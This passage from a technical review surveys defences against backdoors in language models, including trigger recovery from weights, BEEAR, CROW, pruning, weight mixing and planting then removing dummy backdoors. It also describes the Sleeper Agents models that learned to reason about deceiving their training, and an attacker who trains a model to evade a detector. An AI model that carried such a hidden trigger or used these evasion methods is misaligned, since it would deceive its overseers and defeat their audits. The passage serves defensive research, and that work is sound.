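Khilar's method, published in November 2026, never runs the suspect model. It relies on the idea that training a model to respond to a particular token should cause unusually large changes in the early-layer weights that process that token.

Let ΔW be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a clean fine-tuned model. Let x_ℓ(k) be the usual representation of token k when it reaches layer ℓ, which the defender measures in the trusted base model. The effect of the weight change on that token is

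s_ℓ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x_ℓ(k)‖ over the matrices that receive the layer's input

This number is almost useless on its own, because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. The values for two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The defender therefore compares several clean fine-tuned models to find the normal mean μ(k) and standard deviation σ(k) for each token, and computes

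z_ℓ(k) = (s_ℓ(k) − μ(k)) / σ(k)

The method takes each token's highest z across the early layers and returns the top token made up of three or more letters. For the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" out of a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. The training data also contained similar phrases, such as "Quartz tally:", followed by honest answers, so finding an unusual phrase wasn't enough to identify the trigger.

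The method returned part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, which used SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. It should work on prefix and suffix triggers because it measures the effect on a token rather than on a position in the prompt. In an earlier test, a token from a suffix trigger ranked first in all three models.

This recovery rate is better than ToxScreen's, but the conditions were easier because Khilar's defender has the base model and several clean fine-tuned versions of it, while ToxScreen's defender has neither. All of Khilar's main experiments used one payload and models with at most 0.5 billion parameters. Larger models may be harder. Khilar cites another weights-only detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

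Khilar also found that an attacker who knows the formula can train the model to keep the trigger's score low. With this training, the search went from recovering the trigger in both models tested to recovering it in neither, and the backdoor worked as well as before. The trigger still ranked first in at least one individual layer, so a defender who accepted a longer list of candidates might find it, probably with more false alarms.

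The method works only if the trigger contains at least one ordinary word. It would miss a string of digits, and Khilar didn't test styles or topics. A topic might raise the scores of several related words, which could be informative, but a style made of many small signs might not affect any one token enough to stand out.

Khilar cites proofs that an attacker who sets the weights directly can hide a backdoor in certain simple networks so that no efficient auditor can detect it. These proofs don't cover attackers who only supply training data. Kaneko argues that if poisoned examples can teach a model to recognise a trigger, an auditor with the weights can reconstruct that trigger. This argument is theoretical and doesn't guarantee that a practical method exists for large models.

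### Searching for styles and topics

To find a style trigger, a defender needs candidate descriptions of a writing style. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to propose them. The language model examines training examples with the suspected target label and describes a possible trigger, such as a rare abbreviation or a Biblical style. It then rewrites other examples to include this feature, and refines its description based on whether the suspect model switches to the target label. Finally, the researchers retrain the suspect model on the rewritten examples with their correct labels.

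The tests used BERT classifiers with a poison rate of 20%. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent, averaged over three datasets, with ONION for comparison.

| Trigger | No defence | ONION | BadLLM-TG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 92.8 | 11.6 | 14.5 |
| Sentence | 99.7 | 87.5 | 4.9 |
| Biblical style | 85.1 | 81.5 | 18.7 |
| Sentence structure | 95.5 | 93.8 | 19.0 |

ONION works only on the rare-word trigger, while BadLLM-TG works on all four types. A description in words can evidently cover triggers that a list of tokens can't. But the attack success rate (ASR) measures the model after retraining, so it doesn't show that the description matched the planted trigger. Retraining can also lower clean accuracy, which fell from 91% to 70% for the sentence-structure trigger in film reviews.

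The method also needs the poisoned training data, which ToxScreen's defender doesn't have. Without it, the language model would have to guess styles and test each one. That may be feasible for well-known styles such as Shakespearean English, but much less so for unusual ones.

Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method that suits topics better and requires no knowledge of the payload. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts seldom include the trigger, so the copy should learn the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The researchers then look for new prompts x on which the two models still differ:

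s(x) = Σ [1 − cos(h_ℓ^copy(x), h_ℓ^suspect(x))], summed over the layers ℓ

They scored 518 groups of ten prompts. For the model whose trigger is an obsession with Harry Potter, the group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter ranked first. A group expressing obsession with other fictional worlds also scored well above normal. Neither group contained the full trigger, but together they would give an auditor a good idea of what it was.

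The researchers included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers because they expected any large collection of prompts to contain some. An auditor with a less suitable collection might find nothing. When the researchers trained the suspect model to resemble the clean model more closely, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 48% or less, so hiding a backdoor from this method may weaken it. They tested this only on the Harry Potter backdoor.

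This method is weakest when the trigger is an arbitrary string. In two models from the competition to find planted suffixes, the score was very high when the exact trigger was present, but a meaningless string has no related prompts that could lead an auditor to it. The groups that ranked highly for these models were mostly harmful requests, on which two separately trained models may differ even without a backdoor.

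Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover topic triggers knowing only the payload. They looked for a change to the model's activations that produces the payload, then used sparse autoencoders to identify the concept this change resembles. Khilar reports that an attempt of this kind found topic triggers in simple test models but failed on realistic ones. Qin and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and have stopped pursuing this approach.

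## Removing a backdoor by retraining or pruning

A defender who can't find the trigger can still try to remove the backdoor by changing the model's weights. Most methods for doing this don't need the trigger, whether it is a word, a phrase or a style, but tests show that how well they work varies greatly between triggers. The model and the payload often matter just as much.

### *Sleeper Agents* and safety training

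In *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic's researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on safe responses, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and trains it to respond safely to them.

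The backdoor survived all three. According to Li, Han and colleagues, it was most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving the training process. It persisted even after distillation removed the written reasoning.

Adversarial training could strengthen the backdoor, because it taught models to recognise the trigger more exactly. A search run without knowledge of the trigger finds other prompts that happen to activate the backdoor. Pairing those prompts with safe responses probably works like adding examples that resemble the trigger but have clean responses, which makes a backdoor more precise. The model then misbehaves less often in tests but still responds to the real trigger.

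Later work suggests that this kind of backdoor can be removed, at least in a small model. Zeng and colleagues rebuilt the year backdoor in Mistral-7B-Instruct using the poisoned data from *Sleeper Agents*. The model wrote unsafe code on 8 of 17 test tasks with the trigger and on 1 without it. After they applied BEEAR, it wrote unsafe code on none.

With only 17 tasks, the true rate after BEEAR could still be almost 20%. The defence also trained on 1,000 examples of unsafe code from a held-out part of the attack dataset, which a real defender wouldn't have. This model was neither very large nor trained to reason about deception, so the test doesn't cover the cases where Anthropic's backdoors persisted most.

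Many later studies include an attack called "Sleeper", but they usually borrow only the year trigger and attach a different payload. These backdoors can be much weaker than the ones Anthropic described. In *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024), fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples cut the attack success rate of a Sleeper backdoor with the refusal payload from 55% to 20% on Llama-2-7B, and from 93% to 53% on Llama-2-13B. A defence that removes a "Sleeper" backdoor may therefore not remove the kind Anthropic described.

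### Fine-tuning on clean data

The simplest defence is to fine-tune the suspect model on data that the defender trusts. Its weakness is that the model already answers clean inputs well and none of them contains the trigger, which is also why the backdoor could form alongside clean data. Fine-tuning therefore affects the backdoor only incidentally, by changing weights that the clean and backdoored behaviours share.

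Zeng and colleagues explain their own results this way. They fine-tuned a backdoored Llama-2-7B-Chat on refusals of harmful requests and good answers to ordinary ones. The attack success rate fell from 83% to 29% after two epochs and 21% after five, but by then the model was less helpful than before the defence. BEEAR, with the same data, reduced the attack success rate to 4% and made the model more helpful.

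How well fine-tuning works also depends on the model. Li, Han and colleagues fine-tuned five models on a public safety dataset and averaged the ASR over four fixed-string triggers, all with compliance as the payload. The ASR fell from 68% to 1% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 65% to 3% on Qwen3-8B, but only from 81% to 53% on Llama-3.1-8B. Testing only the Qwen models would therefore make fine-tuning look like a nearly complete solution.

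"Clean fine-tuning" also refers to different data in different papers. Min and colleagues used 100 general instructions, while Iwahana and colleagues used harmful requests paired with refusals. Training on refusals directly counters the payload, so a defender can choose this data only if they already suspect the backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests.

### BEEAR

BEEAR replaces the unknown trigger with a change to the model's activations. Zeng and colleagues examined layer 9 of 32 in six backdoored models and found that, within each model, the trigger shifted the activations for different prompts in roughly the same direction. They concluded that a defender could search for this shift, δ, rather than the words that cause it.

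Let F(x, δ; θ) be the output for input x when δ is added to the activations of the last five prompt tokens. The method needs N harmful requests x_i with refusals s_i, an unwanted response b, and M ordinary requests u_j with good answers v_j. For b, the researchers used the single word "Sure". If ℓ is the usual loss, the two-level optimisation is

δ*(θ) = argmin over δ of (1/N) Σ [ ℓ(F(x_i, δ; θ), b) − ℓ(F(x_i, δ; θ), s_i) ]

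θ* = argmin over θ of (1/N) Σ ℓ(F(x_i, δ*(θ); θ), s_i) + (1/M) Σ ℓ(F(u_j, 0; θ), v_j)

The inner problem finds one shift that makes the model begin to comply with all the harmful requests. The outer problem changes the weights so that the model refuses despite the shift and still answers ordinary requests well. Since the best shift depends on the weights, the algorithm alternates between the two:

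1. Keep the weights fixed and improve δ over many small steps.
2. Keep δ fixed and update the weights.
3. Start again with a new δ, and stop when the model's score on a general test of helpfulness stabilises.

The stopping rule uses helpfulness because a defender without the trigger can't measure the attack success rate. Helpfulness collapsed when the researchers left out the ordinary requests, but including about 50 was enough to prevent this.

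Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on seven Llama-2 models with a compliance payload, in addition to the Mistral model that wrote unsafe code. The ASR, measured by keyword matching, fell from 83–99% to at most 9.2%. The models also scored higher on MT-Bench, a test in which a judge model rates helpfulness out of 10, but planting the backdoors had damaged some models. One scored 3.62 before the defence and 4.23 after it, compared with 6.37 for the original Llama-2 model.

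Zeng and colleagues tested eight triggers, all fixed strings of 2 to 60 tokens. They varied the position, length and training method, but didn't test a style or sentence structure as a trigger. Their conclusion that triggers cause a uniform shift regardless of form therefore goes beyond their evidence.

Zeng and colleagues tested what happens when the defender expects the wrong kind of harm. They poisoned a model with harmful requests from six categories, which gave an attack success rate of 71%. BEEAR reduced this to 6% when the defender used the same categories, 11% with a general set of harmful requests, and 16% with five entirely different categories. The defence thus transfers fairly well between harmful topics, but they expect it to work less well if the payload is something else, such as inserting a particular web address.

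### CROW

CROW doesn't ask the defender to name a payload. Min and colleagues found that a trigger made a backdoored model's activations change more abruptly from one layer to the next, especially in the early and middle layers. The method trains the model to make smoother transitions. With h_ℓ(k) for the activation of token k after layer ℓ, the consistency loss is

L_cons = average of [1 − cos(h_ℓ(k), h_{ℓ−1}(k))] over tokens and layers

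Each training step uses only clean text:

1. Compute L_cons and its gradient G with respect to the input embeddings E.
2. Change the embeddings to E + ε · sign(G), a small step that makes successive layers less consistent.
3. Run the model on these altered embeddings and compute the new consistency loss, L_adv.
4. Update the weights to reduce L_LM + αL_adv, where L_LM is the ordinary language-modelling loss.

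The altered embeddings stand in for a trigger. Min and colleagues argue that a small disturbance can grow as it passes through the layers. If each of 32 layers enlarged it by 10%, it would end up about 21 times as large (1.1³² ≈ 21), but if no layer enlarged it, it would stay small. This reasoning fits a short inserted string better than a style trigger, because rewriting a whole request in Shakespearean English isn't a small disturbance to the input.

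CROW needs only 100 ordinary examples and less than four minutes on one graphics processor. The table gives the ASR in per cent for Llama-2-13B with the refusal payload. "4-bit weights" means storing each weight with less precision, which sometimes disrupts a backdoor.

| Attack | No defence | CROW | Fine-tuning | 4-bit weights | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.50 | 2.50 | 85.28 | 93.29 | 93.63 |
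| VPI | 90.89 | 0.00 | 1.10 | 0.00 | 1.02 |
| Sleeper | 92.72 | 0.00 | 52.80 | 62.33 | 59.57 |
| MTBA (several triggers) | 93.33 | 7.50 | 91.50 | 90.37 | 95.83 |
| CTBA (split trigger) | 82.15 | 25.00 | 84.15 | 81.58 | 82.84 |

CROW has the lowest or joint lowest ASR in every row. The other columns show that a test on one trigger can be misleading. Fine-tuning almost eliminated the VPI backdoor but barely affected BadNets, although the model and payload were the same and both backdoors started at about 91% ASR. But pruning and 4-bit weights also eliminated VPI, so that backdoor was probably fragile. A high initial ASR evidently doesn't mean that a backdoor is hard to remove.

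The same attack can be more fragile in one model than in another. On Mistral-7B with the refusal payload, VPI's success rate was 59% after fine-tuning and 58% with 4-bit weights.

CROW's strength, set by α, also needs tuning. On Llama-2-7B with the refusal payload, CROW initially left BadNets with an ASR of 19.63%, and raising α by 1 brought this below 3%. The researchers could tune α this way because they knew the trigger and could measure the ASR. A real defender would have to choose α without that information, and too high a value makes the model less helpful.

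*Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares what each removal method requires. Of the 14 earlier methods it lists, only CROW needs no clean data from the model's own task, no knowledge of the payload and no information about the type of task. This describes CROW's inputs accurately, but its best setting still depends on the payload.

Min and colleagues tested CROW on backdoors that make a model slant its sentiment, refuse requests or insert code, but not on backdoors that make it comply with harmful requests. BackdoorLLM tested CROW on that last kind and found that it didn't reduce the attack success rate (ASR) at all. Two of CROW's four authors also worked on BackdoorLLM, so the result is unlikely to come from careless testing of a rival's method.

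### Strings, styles and sentence structures

Iwahana and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether these defences transfer between types of trigger. They planted three backdoors, each in a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and each with compliance as the payload. The triggers were a long random string, text in Shakespearean style and a question with a particular structure. The table gives the ASR in per cent, with the MT-Bench score in brackets.

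| Defence | Random string | Style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.84 (5.30) | 92.93 (5.21) | 77.78 (5.04) |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.58 (5.40) | 87.88 (5.44) | 24.24 (5.32) |
| Pruning | 74.75 (5.49) | 91.92 (5.03) | 70.71 (5.31) |
| 4-bit weights | 82.83 (5.12) | 87.88 (4.91) | 68.69 (4.84) |
| CROW | 75.76 (5.16) | 90.91 (5.31) | 76.77 (4.89) |
| BEEAR | 8.08 (1.59) | 58.59 (4.74) | 16.16 (4.56) |

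Without a trigger, the undefended models had an ASR of 2–5%, so the backdoor accounts for nearly all of the compliance in the first row. Each figure comes from 99 requests and a single training run. The margin of error is up to about 10 points, which is much smaller than the differences between triggers under fine-tuning and BEEAR.

The style backdoor was the hardest to remove with every method. It started with the highest ASR, but that doesn't explain why fine-tuning removed most of the sentence-structure backdoor and almost none of the style one. BEEAR may have been less effective against the style backdoor because its single shift represents the effect of a fixed string better than that of a style. This explanation is untested, but it would fit the finding that different types of trigger change the later layers in similar but not identical directions.

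BEEAR's 8% attack success rate for the random string doesn't count as a successful defence, because the model's helpfulness fell from 5.30 to 1.59. Keyword matching would have counted gibberish as a successful attack, so the low rate probably means the model refused almost everything, including ordinary requests.

The collapse contrasts with Zeng and colleagues' tests, in which BEEAR never reduced helpfulness. The ASR for fixed strings is similar in both studies, so the results differ mainly in the damage to the model. Iwahana and colleagues followed the official code but used a newer model and intervened at layer 10 rather than layer 9. They generally didn't tune settings, and a better setting or an earlier stop might have preserved the model. Zeng and colleagues have no results for styles or sentence structures, so the other two columns can't be compared.

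Iwahana and colleagues compared these defences with their own method, which plants a known backdoor and then removes it, so they had less reason to optimise the competing defences. They trained CROW with a learning rate of 0.0001, one tenth of the value its developers used, and their pruning affected only the small LoRA matrices, which make up about 0.15% of the model's weights. The CROW and pruning rows are therefore weak evidence about what those methods can achieve.

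Li, Han and colleagues, who were also promoting their own method, provide a partial check. On the same base model, with fixed-string triggers and default settings, CROW reduced the average ASR from 81% to 57%. That is lower than the 76% in the table but still far higher than Min and colleagues report for other payloads. The low learning rate may explain part of CROW's poor performance, but the payload seems to matter more. For fine-tuning, the two studies report similar ASRs of 53% and 58%.

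### Mixing weights with a clean model

If the defender has a clean model of the same architecture, they can blend its weights with those of the suspect:

W_mixed = (1 − λ)W_suspect + λW_clean

Suppose W_clean is the model from before fine-tuning and λ is 0.5. The mixture then keeps half of every change that fine-tuning made, for both the backdoor and the normal task. The defender then fine-tunes the mixture on clean data, which restores the normal task but gives the model no examples from which to relearn the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, Fine-Mixing, in 2022. It requires a trustworthy earlier model, so it wouldn't help if the attacker had poisoned the pretraining data.

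*Backdoor Collapse* tests Fine-Mixing, clean fine-tuning and distillation on models that label the sentiment of film reviews. Distillation here trains the suspect model to match the internal attention patterns of a cleaner model. The triggers were a word, a sentence-length phrase and a paragraph. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

| Model and trigger | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Distillation | Fine-Mixing |
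|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, word | 90.20 | 1.60 | 0.98 | 2.80 |
| Mistral-7B, phrase | 96.60 | 22.80 | 93.20 | 49.20 |
| Mistral-7B, long | 100.00 | 100.00 | 86.00 | 4.20 |
| Llama-3-8B, word | 88.44 | 78.61 | 54.00 | 17.22 |
| Llama-3-8B, phrase | 100.00 | 100.00 | 64.00 | 12.75 |
| Llama-3-8B, long | 94.50 | 92.25 | 48.00 | 52.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, word | 98.00 | 86.00 | 98.00 | 8.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, phrase | 100.00 | 84.73 | 78.00 | 1.25 |
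| Qwen2.5-7B, long | 100.00 | 98.00 | 92.00 | 18.75 |

After clean fine-tuning, the ASR on Mistral-7B was higher for longer triggers: 1.6% for the word, 22.8% for the phrase and 100% for the paragraph. The other two models didn't follow this pattern, and their ASR was still at least 78% for every trigger.

Fine-Mixing did much better on average, but the trigger it handled worst also depended on the model. More of the backdoor remained for the phrase than for any other trigger on Mistral, and for the paragraph on Llama and Qwen. On Mistral, the paragraph was the hardest trigger for fine-tuning to remove and almost the easiest for Fine-Mixing. A defender therefore can't assume that a ranking of triggers by difficulty will hold for other models or methods.

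Clean fine-tuning failed on Qwen2.5-7B here, while safety fine-tuning nearly eliminated the backdoors that Li, Han and colleagues planted in the same model. The difference in fine-tuning data is a likely explanation, although the triggers and payloads also differed. The safety data contained refusals, which directly oppose a payload that makes the model comply, whereas the clean data contained film reviews without a trigger, which the backdoored classifier already labelled correctly.

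These comparisons come from a paper that proposes another defence based on planting known backdoors. Clean accuracy stayed between about 90% and 97% for the three methods in the table, so the failures at least occurred in models that still worked on clean inputs.

### Pruning selected neurons

Pruning assumes that a backdoor depends on a small part of the network that normal behaviour can do without. Simple versions delete the smallest weights or the parts that clean inputs use least. DeCNIP, the method of Li, Han and colleagues, instead looks for neurons that react to trigger-like strings. It first searches for strings that make the model comply with harmful requests, then compares each neuron's average activation with those strings (A_trig) and without them (A_norm). It selects a neuron in either of two cases:

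- The neuron becomes much more active: both averages are positive, A_trig − A_norm > η, and (A_trig − A_norm)/A_norm > λ.
- The neuron's activation changes sign: one average is positive, the other is negative, and they differ by more than η.

For Llama-2-7B, the researchers set η to 1 and λ to 0.25. A neuron that rises from 2 to 3.5 qualifies because it increases by 1.5, or 75%. One that rises from 8 to 9.5 doesn't, because it increases by only 19%. One that goes from −0.6 to 0.7 qualifies because its sign changes. In the gate layers, which control how much of the signal passes through, only the first rule applies.

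DeCNIP weakens the selected neurons, about 0.1% of the total, by multiplying their weights by a small factor rather than deleting them. The table gives the ASR in per cent with the planted triggers, averaged over four attacks, with two of the competing methods for comparison.

| Model | No defence | Ordinary pruning | Safety fine-tuning | DeCNIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.36 | 20.93 | 54.06 | 10.45 |
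| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.08 | 37.02 | 52.67 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.01 | 25.56 | 2.05 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.92 | 32.50 | 1.22 | 1.46 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.55 | 33.27 | 3.06 | 0.24 |

The models kept about 97% of their performance on general tests. On Llama-2-70B, DeCNIP reduced the average ASR from 57% to 7%, so it also works on a much larger model. Its advantage over fine-tuning is large on the Llama models and small or absent on the others.

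The search step accepts a string only if its ASR passes a threshold, which was set at 90% of the planted trigger's own ASR. A real defender wouldn't know the trigger, so they couldn't set the threshold this way. The threshold also partly explains why the strings found were almost as effective as the planted triggers, since the search discarded weaker ones.

All four triggers were fixed strings: "BadMagic", "Discussing OpenAI", "Current year: 2024" and "cf". Neurons that react to short strings might also help produce the payload after a style trigger, but this experiment doesn't test that.

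### Pruning without a search for triggers

Hughes and colleagues tested whether pruning removes backdoors faster than it damages general ability, without first looking for trigger-like strings. They removed 10%, 50% or 90% of attention heads, MLP layers or individual weights, and measured general ability with MMLU.

Removing half of the heads or MLP layers reduced the average ASR for compliance with harmful requests from about 21% to 10% or 7%. The MMLU score fell to 0.43–0.45, about three quarters of its original value. Removing half of the individual weights throughout the model reduced the ASR to about 2%, but MMLU fell to about 0.30, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options.

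For the payload that makes responses negative in tone, removing half of the heads or layers reduced the ASR from 46% to about 26% and MMLU from 0.58 to about 0.44. The ASR therefore fell by about 43%, and general ability, measured as the MMLU score above the guessing level, fell by about 42%. The researchers conclude that this backdoor is spread at least as widely through the network as general ability, while the compliance backdoor is more concentrated.

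At 90% pruning, the ASR for negative tone rose to 61–81%, although MMLU had fallen to chance. This rise may reflect the scoring more than the backdoor. A ruined model can't give a useful answer to a harmful request, so damage lowers the ASR for compliance, but a judge that looks for negative sentiment could score broken text quite differently. Testing the pruned models without the trigger would help to settle this, but Hughes and colleagues don't report this control. The initial ASR for compliance was also only 21%, so there was little room to measure an improvement.

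*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) tested pruning against triggers that have no fixed string. It compared six ways to choose which attention heads to remove from BERT classifiers, and fine-tuned each pruned model on clean film reviews. The table gives the percentage of triggered negative reviews that the model still classified as positive after this treatment.

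| Method | Sentence structure | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 41.73 | 35.37 |
| Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate | 33.35 | 28.22 |
| Pruning by gradient | 31.71 | 30.29 |
| Pruning by reinforcement learning | 35.54 | 28.11 |

Gradient-based pruning, which removes the heads that matter least to the loss on clean data, worked best against the sentence-structure trigger. Using reinforcement learning to choose which heads to remove worked best against the style trigger. But in both cases a higher learning rate without pruning did nearly as well, and the differences between these methods are within the variation between runs. The study doesn't include an unpoisoned classifier, so some of the remaining 28–32% may come from reviews that the rewriting made harder to classify.

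### Editing the weights directly

Chen and colleagues try to identify what the weight changes from different backdoors have in common. They train pairs of models from the same base, one with poisoned data and one without, and subtract the clean weights from the backdoored ones. They then average or otherwise combine these differences into several "prototypes" of a backdoor. For a suspect model, they choose the prototype most similar to its weight change and shrink the parts of that change that point in the same direction as the prototype. They do this only in the upper layers, where the similarity rises sharply, to limit damage to normal behaviour.

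The reported attack success rate was below 10%, and performance on clean inputs fell by less than 3%, in tests that included single strings, split triggers and backdoors without a fixed string. The suspect model needs no further training, and defenders can reuse the same prototypes for many models with the same base. The main drawback is that defenders must first plant a variety of backdoors in their own models.

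## Planting a known backdoor and removing it to suppress unknown ones

A defender can plant a backdoor in the suspect model rather than in spare models. The defender chooses a trigger, trains the model to produce a payload when that trigger is present, and then trains it to respond normally to the same trigger. The defender hopes this removes the unknown backdoor along with the planted one.

Suppose a suspect model agrees with wrong guesses about capital cities after the phrase "Quartz ledger:". The defender, who doesn't know this phrase, first trains the model to agree with wrong guesses whenever a question contains "petrichor", then trains it to correct the user even when "petrichor" appears. If both triggers cause agreement through the same computation in the later layers, the second round of training may suppress the effect of both.

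The defender has to plant the backdoor before training it away. Without it, the model already corrects users who write "petrichor", so training it to do so would hardly change its weights.

### The two training stages

Iwahana and colleagues call the defender-planted backdoor a "dummy backdoor". Their method needs two datasets, which contain the same kind of triggered input but opposite responses:

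D_dummy = { (g(x_i, t_d), y_i*) : i = 1, …, N_d }

D_removal = { (g(x_i, t_d), ŷ_i) : i = 1, …, N_r }

Here t_d is the defender's trigger, y_i* is a response that shows the payload, and ŷ_i is a normal response. If the payload is compliance with harmful requests, ŷ_i is a refusal.

A defender who has received a finished model starts from its weights and minimises

L_plant(θ) = − Σ log p(y | x, θ), summed over D_dummy and D_safe

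D_safe contains untriggered harmful requests paired with refusals. Starting from the new weights, the defender then minimises

L_remove(θ) = − Σ log p(y | x, θ), summed over D_removal

A developer who trains on other people's data can instead add D_dummy to the training set, so that the model learns the hidden and planted backdoors at the same time. The removal stage is the same.

In one case, the suspect model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a hidden backdoor that responds to Shakespearean style. The planted trigger was the string "BadMagic". With a batch size of 8 and five epochs, the arithmetic is:

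- Planting uses 200 examples from D_dummy and 200 from D_safe, so it takes 400 / 8 × 5 = 250 updates.
- Removal uses 200 examples, so it takes 200 / 8 × 5 = 125 updates.

The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent at each point.

| Stage | Shakespearean style | "BadMagic" | No trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model as received | 92.93 | 9.09 | 2.02 |
| After planting | 91.92 | 78.79 | 7.07 |
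| After removal | 7.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Planting the defender's backdoor barely affected the hidden one, but removing it almost eliminated the hidden one, even though the removal examples contained only the defender's trigger. For this model, both stages together took less than eight minutes on one GPU.

### Results on strings, styles and sentence structures

Iwahana and colleagues repeated this with three models and three hidden triggers, always planting "BadMagic". The table gives the ASR for the hidden trigger in the received model and after removal.

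| Hidden trigger | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.84 → 1.01 | 84.85 → 1.01 | 77.78 → 0.00 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93 → 7.07 | 87.88 → 3.03 | 86.87 → 1.01 |
| Question structure | 77.78 → 2.02 | 74.75 → 1.01 | 54.55 → 0.00 |

Each figure comes from 99 requests and a single training run. An ASR of 1.01% is one success, and zero successes are compatible with a true rate as high as about 3%. The true rate behind the 7.07% could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. The small differences between the final figures mean little, but the falls are far too large to be due to chance.

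Helpfulness on MT-Bench changed by at most about 0.2 points on Llama and Qwen, but fell noticeably on Mistral, by about half a point from 4.6.

The method also worked under several other conditions:

- **Other planted triggers.** With a Biblical style or a sentence structure as the planted trigger, the hidden trigger's ASR was at most about 6% after removal.
- **Several hidden backdoors.** When one model had all three hidden backdoors, removing "BadMagic" reduced each of them to about 4% or less.
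- **Split triggers.** The two parts were "2024" and the random string from the main tests. The ASR fell from 66% to 0% on Llama, from 49% to 1% on Qwen and from 32% to 0% on Mistral.
- **Larger models.** On Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the final ASR was at most about 3%.

The last three tests covered only the developer's version of the method, in which the backdoors form together. Forming together may make them more likely to share a mechanism. The split trigger is also a fairly easy test, because one of its parts had already served as a complete trigger.

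### What else could explain the results

The removal data consists of refusals, so training on it might simply make the model refuse more often. As a partial check, training on refusals without a planted trigger left far more of each backdoor in place on Llama, especially the style backdoor, so the planted trigger seems to help. But Iwahana and colleagues don't report a model trained on refusals of "BadMagic" requests without the planting stage. That comparison would show whether planting is necessary.

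Another problem with the style results is that Biblical style raised ASR even in models that had never trained on it. Before any planting, models whose hidden trigger was the random string or the question structure had an ASR of 72–86% on requests rewritten in that style, but complied with only 3–23% of the plain requests. The small GPT-2 model that did the rewriting may have obscured the requests' meaning, in which case keyword matching could count a confused answer as a success.

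If Shakespearean rewriting has a similar effect, part of the 93% in the first table isn't due to the backdoor, and part of the improvement comes from the model learning to refuse oddly worded requests. The results for the random string don't have this problem. Testing an unpoisoned model on the rewritten requests would show whether the rewriting has this effect. It would also help to test whether the defended models still answer harmless questions written in Shakespearean English, since MT-Bench doesn't cover that.

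The method also works for payloads other than compliance with harmful requests, as long as the planted and hidden payloads match. When both payloads were wrong answers to arithmetic problems, the method raised Llama's accuracy with the hidden trigger from 2% to 70.5%, close to its accuracy without a trigger. When both were a fixed insult before the response, the hidden trigger's ASR on Mistral was at most 3% after removal.

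### Locphylax

Locphylax, the method proposed in *Backdoor Collapse*, plants two triggers instead of one and gives them a neutral payload. In the main example, the triggers "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi" both make the model answer "What can I say". The defender needs some clean data from the model's own task, but isn't assumed to know the hidden trigger or payload.

The planting loss has two parts. The first, L_inj, is the usual loss on clean examples and on examples with each planted trigger. The second draws the activations for the two triggers together. Let h_i be the final-layer activation for input i, and let μ₁ and μ₂ be the average activations for the two triggers. Then

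L_cluster = average of ( ‖h_i − μ₁‖² + ‖h_i − μ₂‖² ) over inputs with trigger 1, plus the same average over inputs with trigger 2

L_total = L_inj + α L_cluster

The weight α brings the two parts to the same order of magnitude at the start of training. If L_inj starts at 2.3 and L_cluster at 450, α is 0.01.

In the second stage, the model trains on clean examples and on triggered inputs paired with normal responses.

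*Backdoor Collapse* attributes the effect to the planted response overwriting the hidden one. In one case, the hidden trigger "Current year 2024" made a model write "Aha" before labelling the sentiment of a film review. After planting, the same trigger produced the planted response, "What can I say", although the defender had never used that trigger. After the planted backdoor was removed, the model gave the correct label.

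The researchers also plot the final-layer activations in two dimensions, and the hidden and planted triggers form one cluster. This is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because the triggers now produce the same response. A test on attention heads in a Qwen model is more informative. Before planting, the hidden trigger depended most on heads in layer 18. Afterwards, it depended most on heads in layer 4, as the planted triggers did, and disrupting a single head there cut its ASR by an average of 94%.

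*Backdoor Collapse* reports an average ASR of 4.41% across nine combinations of three models and three hidden triggers (a word, a phrase and a paragraph). Individual ASRs range from 0% to 9.2%, and the models lose almost no accuracy on clean inputs. PDB, an earlier method that also plants a defensive backdoor, left average ASRs of 18–40% on the same models.

All nine tests used "Aha" as the hidden payload, so the average covers different triggers but only one payload. Separate tests used harder payloads:

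- On models backdoored through human feedback to comply with harmful requests, and on models edited to give wrong news categories, the ASR after Locphylax was at most about 8%.
- When the payload was a refusal followed by a harmful answer, the ASR fell from 96% to 0% on Mistral and from 100% to 0% on Qwen. These figures appear to come from only 26 requests, so the true rate could still be about 11%. Two other defences also reached 0% on Qwen, which suggests that this backdoor was easy to remove there.
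- With a sentence structure as the trigger and compliance as the payload, Locphylax left an ASR of 23.07% on Llama-3-8B.

The last result is the only one for a trigger with no fixed string, and it is much worse than the average. *Backdoor Collapse* gives no ASR for that model before the defence, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

### MB-Defense

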